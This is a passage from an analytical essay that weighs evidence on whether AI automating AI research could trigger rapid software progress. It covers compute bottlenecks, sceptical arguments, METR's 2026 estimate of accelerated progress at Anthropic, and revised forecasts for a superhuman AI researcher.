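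Companies could settle the dispute with data that is fairly easy to produce. They would need to train this year's software at last year's scale, calculate how much compute last year's software needs to match it, and publish both figures along with the growth in their research effort. Davidson asks companies to publish such data. So far he has only rumours of tenfold yearly gains and a guess about how companies calculate them.

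### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Even if the measured efficiency gains are right, AI researchers may run short of compute for testing ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. In their formula, multiplying labour by 900 while compute stays fixed raises research input 30-fold, before accounting for duplicated work. If research input were instead the harmonic mean of labour and compute, which makes them depend more strongly on each other, the same increase in labour would less than double it.

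According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour can substitute for compute range from not at all to easily. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress but not stop it. But none of these researchers has worked at a company where labour increased 900-fold with no extra chips.

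Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Epoch AI. Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still test ideas at the largest scale those chips allow, but only a few at a time.

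Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In the median simulation, software improves that much in just under three months. Erdil and Barnett's view is therefore compatible with a sharp burst of progress, but the burst would yield about one year's worth of AI progress instead of four or more.

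The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will grow at a sustained, accelerating rate, and that supporters have not provided strong enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt are that ideas become harder to find, that some bottleneck usually appears, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

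The models already include diminishing returns in *r*, so diminishing returns do not refute them. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown *r* to be above 1, and even a high *r* today would not show that returns stay high through many doublings. His point about linear gains affects how to interpret the results. Three years of AI progress in one year is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, but it need not make an AI 1,000 times as intelligent in any useful sense.

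### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI had begun to speed up AI research well before full automation. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

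METR then published a much higher estimate for one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

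*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of those factors may be the arrival of reasoning models, which *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) linked to faster progress on three of four measures.

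Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers. It seems fairly certain that progress has sped up, since even the lowest estimate is above 1, but the size of the speedup is less certain. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

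*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a doubling of overall progress would imply a roughly tenfold speed-up of research labour. If software and compute each supply half of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally for software, labour has to speed up by three squared, or nine times. The estimate is slightly higher than nine because faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up.

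A threefold increase in software progress is already within the 2- to 32-fold range that Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation. Yet METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Full automation could therefore bring a larger speed-up than the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. But fewer easy improvements could be left when it begins, since AI is already helping to find them.

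Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from METR's estimate whether *r* is above 1, because AI was taking over more research tasks during this period, which can raise the pace even if *r* is low, and Anthropic was still adding compute. To test *r*, researchers would need to measure software progress several times in succession and remove the effects of new chips and newly automated tasks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

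The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* changed their predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's most bullish member had previously given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

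Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They get the earliest date by keeping only the runs of their older model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That date moves later when they also require the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Several of the methods depend on the same METR estimate, so their agreement on roughly 2027 is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI's real contribution is 1.3-fold, much of the reason for the revision disappears.

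Progress also remains uneven across research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's updated tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports continued exponential gains on some tasks, but much weaker results on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Tadepalli's high figure for capability comes from METR's earlier tests, so it may overstate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.
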